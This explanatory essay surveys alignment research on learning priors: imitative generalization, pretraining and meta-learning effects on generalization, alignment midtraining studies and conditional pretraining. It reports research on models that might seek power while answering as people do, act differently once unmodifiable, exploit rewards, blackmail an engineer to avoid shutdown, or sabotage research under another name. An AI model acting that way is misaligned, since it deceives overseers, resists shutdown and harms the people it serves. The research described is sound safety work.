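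People often judge plausibility poorly. Many physicists in 1900 would have given quantum mechanics a very low rating. Enough data can correct this, because the penalty from a low prior is fixed while the likelihood term grows with every example, as with the 148 photographs. But if the competing versions of Z agree on all of D, the data can't distinguish between them, however much there is, and a bad prior will lead to a bad choice.

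A possible reply is that people can defer to the network's prior where they think it is better than their own, by rating "trust the network here" highly. They have nothing better than their considered judgement for making that choice. This is fair, but it helps only if people can tell where their judgement is weak. Discussing debates on AXRP, Barnes said she could recognize a suspicious line of argument in mechanics but would have no idea what counts as reasonable in quantum physics.

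Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger discuss another, more technical problem in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022). The formula requires a probability for the whole of Z, but people can only consider a few statements at once. If Z contained 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, the probability that all were true would be about 0.004%. If they were 1,000 ways of saying the same thing, it would be about 99%. So the rating depends heavily on how the statements are related.

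Sorting statements into separate topics doesn't solve this. Irving imagines a long series of statements that starts with a description of a husky and ends with the statement that tomatoes are usually red. Each statement is almost equivalent to the next, so there is no natural place to divide the series, even though its two ends are unrelated.

Irving hoped that judgements about small groups of statements might be enough to calculate the probability of the whole. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that pairs are not always enough. In one version, the three statements are "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4". Each statement has a probability of ½, each pair has a probability of ¼, and all three are true together if the roll is 1, so the probability of the whole is also ¼. If the last statement is changed to "the roll is 2 or 3", every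 single statement and every pair keeps the same probability, but all three can no longer be true together. A dishonest debater could cite the probabilities of the pairs to make an impossible Z look reasonable.

Shah suggested a debate in which two AI systems that disagree about the probability of Z keep dividing the text until they disagree about a single sentence, which a person can judge. Irving replied that this seems to assume that pairs are enough. He thought an approximate version of the assumption might still work if researchers understood when it fails and left a margin for error, but he was not sure the scheme would work at all. People's task is easier if they compare two versions of Z that differ in one sentence, but the plausibility of that sentence can depend on all the others.

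### Human-like answers from a model with other aims

Training the third model on human labels rewards it for generalizing as people do. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Shah's point that this does not guarantee the model will generalize that way. It might seek power and give human-like answers only as long as they serve that goal.

Imitative generalization makes such behaviour easier to catch. People can use Z to label any new input, so developers can check any answer and would soon notice if a model misled them on a large share of questions. Rare failures are harder to find. If the model gives a disastrous answer to one new input in 100,000, a random check of 10,000 answers has about a 90% chance of finding no disastrous answers.

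The new inputs are also never quite a random sample from one fixed distribution. *Notes on Learning the Prior* mentions that a model could keep track of the date, or learn to tell when its developers can no longer modify it. All the checked answers would then come from before a certain date, or from while the developers could still modify the model. It concludes that the scheme does little about learned systems with aims of their own, which were half of the reason for proposing it.

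### How the proposal has changed

In her post, Barnes described imitative generalization as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. On AXRP in April 2021, she said nobody had a version that seemed likely to work, and that the right direction was clearer than the method.

Christiano also changed his view of Z, which he had first imagined as a text much larger than a neural network, with another model producing parts of it on request. About a year later, in a comment quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he said that Z would probably have to reflect the structure of the network that ordinary training produces. Irving likewise thought that Z might end up being the network's weights. In that case, the proposal comes close to "microscope AI", interpretability researcher Chris Olah's idea that people could train a network, study what it has learned and use that knowledge themselves without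 ever deploying the network. However, imitative generalization would search for an understandable object from the start instead of extracting one afterwards.

In *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* (June 2021), Christiano suggested applying the idea only to the translation from an AI system's concepts to human ones, the "dictionary" of the vault example. Since the translation ends in human concepts, people might be able to read and rate part of it even if they could not understand the system's own model of the world. He did not see how to turn this into an algorithm. The report on eliciting latent knowledge later replaced the post.

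No published experiment appears to have tested the full scheme. The closest work optimizes prompts. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, one language model carries out tasks under a system prompt. A second model receives examples of the first model's answers with the rewards they earned, and proposes a better prompt. This repeats, keeping the prompts that score best. Because the first model's weights don't change, any strategy the process discovers should appear in the prompt.

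The researchers ran this on tasks whose reward could be exploited. According to the abstract, published by the research training programme MATS, the resulting prompts described the exploits in clear language. Deleting those descriptions before testing made the model behave better and kept the legitimate improvements. This is encouraging for searching over text, since the prompts worked and, unlike the "evil twins", made sense to people. One probable reason is that a language model wrote the proposals.

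Deleting the exploits also applies human judgement to Z, but crudely, and only after a search guided by reward alone. The people deleting the exploits only had to recognize cheating, which is easier than judging which of two reasonable accounts of the data will hold in new situations. A language model then applied the edited prompt, so the model's inductive bias still determined what it did wherever the prompt gave no instruction.

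## Building the prior before fine-tuning

Imitative generalization would have people extrapolate in place of the network. Developers can instead try to change how the network extrapolates by training it on something else before fine-tuning. With the same fine-tuning examples and loss, the two-feature model's starting weights determined which of the perfect fits training reached, so they acted as a prior.

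### Same examples, different rules

Pretraining can make a network with more than one layer favour some features in fine-tuning, even if its predictions are reset to zero first. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analysed a simple network in which each feature's coefficient is the product of a hidden weight and an output weight. After pretraining, they reset the network so that it predicted zero for every input. The hidden weights of features that had been useful in pretraining were still large, which made those features' coefficients grow faster in fine-tuning.

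Suppose the two layers start pretraining at the same scale and the reset leaves the output weights close to zero. On the two-feature data, their result then implies that fine-tuning gives x1 the coefficient

w1 = r1/(r1 + r2), where r = c + √(c² + b²) for each feature

Here b is the coefficient the feature had after pretraining, and c is the scale of the weights before pretraining. If pretraining used only x1, with b = 1 for x1 and b = 0 for x2, and c is 0.1, then w1 is about 0.85. If c is 10, w1 is about 0.50, because the initial weights were so large that pretraining hardly changed their proportions. Large output weights after the reset also weaken the preference. Anguita and colleagues found that the same properties of the starting weights affected generalization in image networks and in transformers trained on arithmetic.

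In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed how pretraining affects which rule a language model learns from ambiguous examples. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the published version, which had seen about 30 billion. They then trained each model to classify sentences, using examples that fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. In one task, every sentence with label 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had "the" before "a". The test sentences fit only one of the two rules, so each model's answers showed which rule it was using.

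Models with little pretraining strongly tended to follow superficial rules, while the published version followed the grammatical rule fairly regularly. The less-trained models could learn the grammatical rules from unambiguous examples, so they represented the right features but did not tend to use them when the examples were ambiguous. Models with more pretraining also generally needed fewer examples that distinguished the two kinds of rule before they switched to the grammatical one. In these experiments, such examples made up 0.1% to 1% of the training set.

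### Training the starting weights on many small tasks

RoBERTa's preference for grammar was a by-product of learning to predict text. Meta-learning aims at the preference directly. The designer chooses a distribution of tasks and repeats three steps:

1. Sample a task, with some examples for training and others for testing.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on the training examples.
3. Measure the copy's error on the test examples, and adjust the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would do better.

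The test examples let the designer specify how the network should generalize from ambiguous data. Suppose that in every task the label is a·x1, where a is 1 or −1, that the training examples always have x1 = x2, and that the test examples include (1, 0). A two-weight model that starts at (p, q) ends with w1 = (a + p − q)/2, which is its output on (1, 0). The best start therefore has p − q = a. If both values of a are equally common, the best compromise is p = q, and the model again gives only half the right answer. Its starting weights can favor one value of a, but they can't make it rely on x1 for both. The two-layer network can do this by starting with a large hidden weight for x1.

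In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) used this method to give a network a prior over languages. Each task was a formal language, a set of strings defined by a rule such as "one or more copies of AB". A Bayesian model generated the rules from a small set of building blocks and gave higher probability to rules that used fewer of them. The researchers meta-trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, on these languages for 25,000 rounds.

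They then tested it on 56 languages not used in meta-learning. An identical network without meta-learning needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner to reach a given score. The meta-trained network needed nearly as few examples as the Bayesian learner and took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian learner took up to seven days. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* applies the same method to learning concepts from a few examples.

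The prior also had some effect on English. After training on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, the meta-trained network predicted new sentences only slightly better than the ordinary one, with a perplexity of 19.67 against 19.75 (lower is better). The gap was larger with a much smaller network and one thirty-second of the text, at 51.2 against 57.4. Even after training on all the text, the meta-trained network was usually better at sentences with deeply repeated structures, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". Repetition was one of the building blocks of the formal languages, and long repetitions are rare in ordinary speech, so the prior had more influence on how the network handled them.

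*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the network has acquired a Bayesian prior. Meta-learning changes the starting weights, but the loss used to learn each new language stays the same. McCoy and Griffiths had also trained on each language for only a few passes through the data (6 to 15 in the cases that Well and colleagues examined). When Well and colleagues trained for longer, the error on new strings rose as the error on the training strings fell. The network could keep lowering its loss by memorizing strings, so it moved away from its starting weights, whereas the starting weights of the two-feature model keep their influence however long training runs.

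They also tested the language in which a number of As is followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, the meta-trained network had a perfect score on the original measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As, and training on 100,000 examples raised this only to 45. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, which works for any length. The network generalized well beyond its examples, the longest of which had 16 As, but it had not learned the intended rule.

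Researchers have also tried to take a prior from people's words. For instance, they can train a network to reproduce people's descriptions of patterns on a grid while it learns to find those patterns. If people call many of the patterns "staircases", this added objective favors representations of staircases, which may help the network recognize a new one sooner. The descriptions affect only what the network represents, so its inductive bias still determines how it uses those representations on a new pattern.

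### Documents about how AI systems behave

Language model developers have tried to build the prior by adding chosen documents to pretraining or to midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They use documents because nobody can write down a Bayesian model of good behaviour and sample tasks from it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). For one model, about 1% of the text was added articles, lectures and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, acts well and explains why it rejected the alternative. The comparison model was trained on the same ordinary text without these additions. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios.

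| Change to the pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios the added documents covered | Bad choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The held-out scenarios came from a textbook on AI safety, and none of the added documents drew on them. The scenarios still involved AI systems facing similar temptations, in the same two-choice format. Both models were then fine-tuned identically on conversations and preferences. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the comparison model. But the good documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, and Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

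OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes such a test. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model and made three copies. They trained one on 230,000 of the good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and the third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller.

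In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones behaved about equally well, and no worse than the copy trained on neither. In one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad documents did best. When the three copies acted as agents, their average results were indistinguishable. The researchers suggest that any documents about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more salient to the model, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. If so, much of what the copies learned from the documents was to pay attention to a topic, and they applied the intended rule only to questions much like the documents.

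Results at Anthropic were more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values and character it wants its Claude models to have, and on fictional stories about AI systems that live up to it. They then tested whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. A large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories targeted such scenarios. The improvement from the constitution documents also persisted through reinforcement learning.

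Anthropic's reinforcement learning used tasks chosen to make the model less harmful, so it trained the model toward the same kind of behavior as the documents did. OpenAI's reinforcement learning had no such aim, which makes it a harder test of whether the documents' effects persist. The documents also differed, with Anthropic's describing the character of the model being trained and Tice and colleagues' describing AI systems in general. No experiment has varied these two factors separately, so it is unclear which one explains the difference in results.

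### Concern for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied concern for animals because ordinary safety training mostly ignores it, which let them follow the value through later training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 2,500 invented reports and policy documents that link AI assistants with concern for animals. They trained a comparison model on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then tested both models on 26 new questions about animal welfare, before and after further training on unrelated instructions.

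| Unrelated examples trained on afterwards | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The advantage of the documents had nearly disappeared after 5,000 examples, partly because the other model improved. The initial gap is also hard to attribute to the format, since the documents gave the model about 27 times as much relevant text.

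The animal documents never mentioned compassion for humans, but in a separate experiment they made a model more compassionate towards people than matched documents about urban density did. This difference remained after instruction training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the effects of their documents may have faded faster than those of Tice and colleagues' documents because their model had already had instruction training when they added the documents.

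### Early or late in pretraining

Tice and colleagues found that the timing of the good documents made little difference. After fine-tuning, the rate of bad choices was 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout pretraining and 15.2% when about a tenth as many appeared only in the last 1%.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a large difference. They attached short first-person comments to about 10% of the documents in a pretraining set of 500 billion tokens. In each comment, an assistant reflects on the text so far in light of a written constitution. One model with 3 billion weights was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another on the same comments only in midtraining, and a third on none. All three then received the same fine-tuning.

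On moral dilemmas that training had not targeted, the model that saw the comments throughout made the risky choice 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining model and 18 points less often than the model without comments. In smaller models, the differences were only about 4 and 2 points. Midtraining alone worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

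The two studies may disagree because one test resembles its added text more closely than the other. Tice and colleagues' documents describe AI systems in situations like those in the test, and a late stage may be enough to teach that. Minder and colleagues' comments are about ordinary web pages, so the model has to apply a general attitude to its own decisions. Each study trained only one model per condition at this scale, so chance differences between runs could also explain some of the disagreement.

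Minder and colleagues also showed that pretraining can supply what fine-tuning leaves out. They removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then tested the models on prompts where that article applied. The model pretrained without comments never cited the missing article, while the model that had seen comments throughout pretraining cited such articles at 21% of its usual rate. Citing an article is weaker evidence than acting on it, however. The benefit on moral dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning answers resembled the comments in style and values. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers to the same prompts apparently did not lead the model to identify the assistant it was learning to play as the writer of the comments.

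### Labels the developer can set

Conditional pretraining doesn't try to make one kind of behaviour the default. The model learns to predict text given a label that describes it, and the developer chooses the label later. An ordinary language model has to infer what kind of text it is continuing. If f is the kind of text, its prediction is

p(next word | context) = Σ p(next word | context, f) · p(f | context)

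summed over all kinds f. Whoever writes the context can therefore change the model's belief about f, as a jailbreak does. A model that receives f as a separate input does not need to infer it.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, built such a model with 3 billion weights. They divided web pages into segments and used a sparse autoencoder on another model to label each segment with features from a list of 844. A separate part of the network reads the labels, and the part that writes text can use them but can't change them. A small trained translator turns a one-sentence description of a new concept into a combination of labels, so users can also control the model with concepts that have no label of their own.

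They also spliced together segments from different sources, which made the context a worse guide to what came next. These splices are distinguishing examples because "follow the label" and "continue in the same vein" predict different text after a splice.

For a controlled comparison, they trained a conditional model with 412 million weights and an ordinary model with 399 million on the same data. They steered both towards 50 concepts, then searched for additions to the user's message that would remove the concept from the answer. After these attacks, the concept's presence, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.25 to 1.50 in the conditional model and at most 0.83 in the ordinary one. Attacks that directly changed the larger model's internal activations weakened its steering about as much as they weakened ordinary methods.

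The control survived instruction training, but that training included steered conversations. The attacks changed the models' inputs and activations but not their weights, so they don't show whether the control would survive unrelated fine-tuning. Behaviour also remains underspecified for any combination of label and context very unlike those in training.

### The ambiguity moves to an earlier stage

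All these methods minimize an ordinary loss, so several rules can still fit the training data. Stories in which AI systems resist temptation fit "AI systems behave well", but they also fit "AI systems in stories like this behave well". Kutasov and colleagues found a similar problem in Claude Sonnet 4, whose safety training had consisted mostly of chat. In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. It seems to have learned, in part, a rule about Claude that did not cover every character it might be asked to play.

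Moving the ambiguity earlier can still help, because earlier training can include far more information. Minder and colleagues attached comments to 51 million documents, which cover a much wider range of situations than any fine-tuning set. Text can also give the reason for an action, which excludes some rules that would fit the action alone. In fine-tuning experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations very similar to those in the test reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the model's values, the best version reduced it to about 3%.

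Any later update can change information that exists only in a model's weights, even if the update is unrelated to that information. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, all of the models followed the constitution less well and made more risky choices. The models that had seen the comments from the start kept their advantage, but they were not clearly better at resisting harmful requests. The success rate of one set of attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across the models.

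Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data restored most of the lost performance in every model. This works because it puts the information back into the objective, but the developer has to know which earlier lessons the new training would otherwise weaken.
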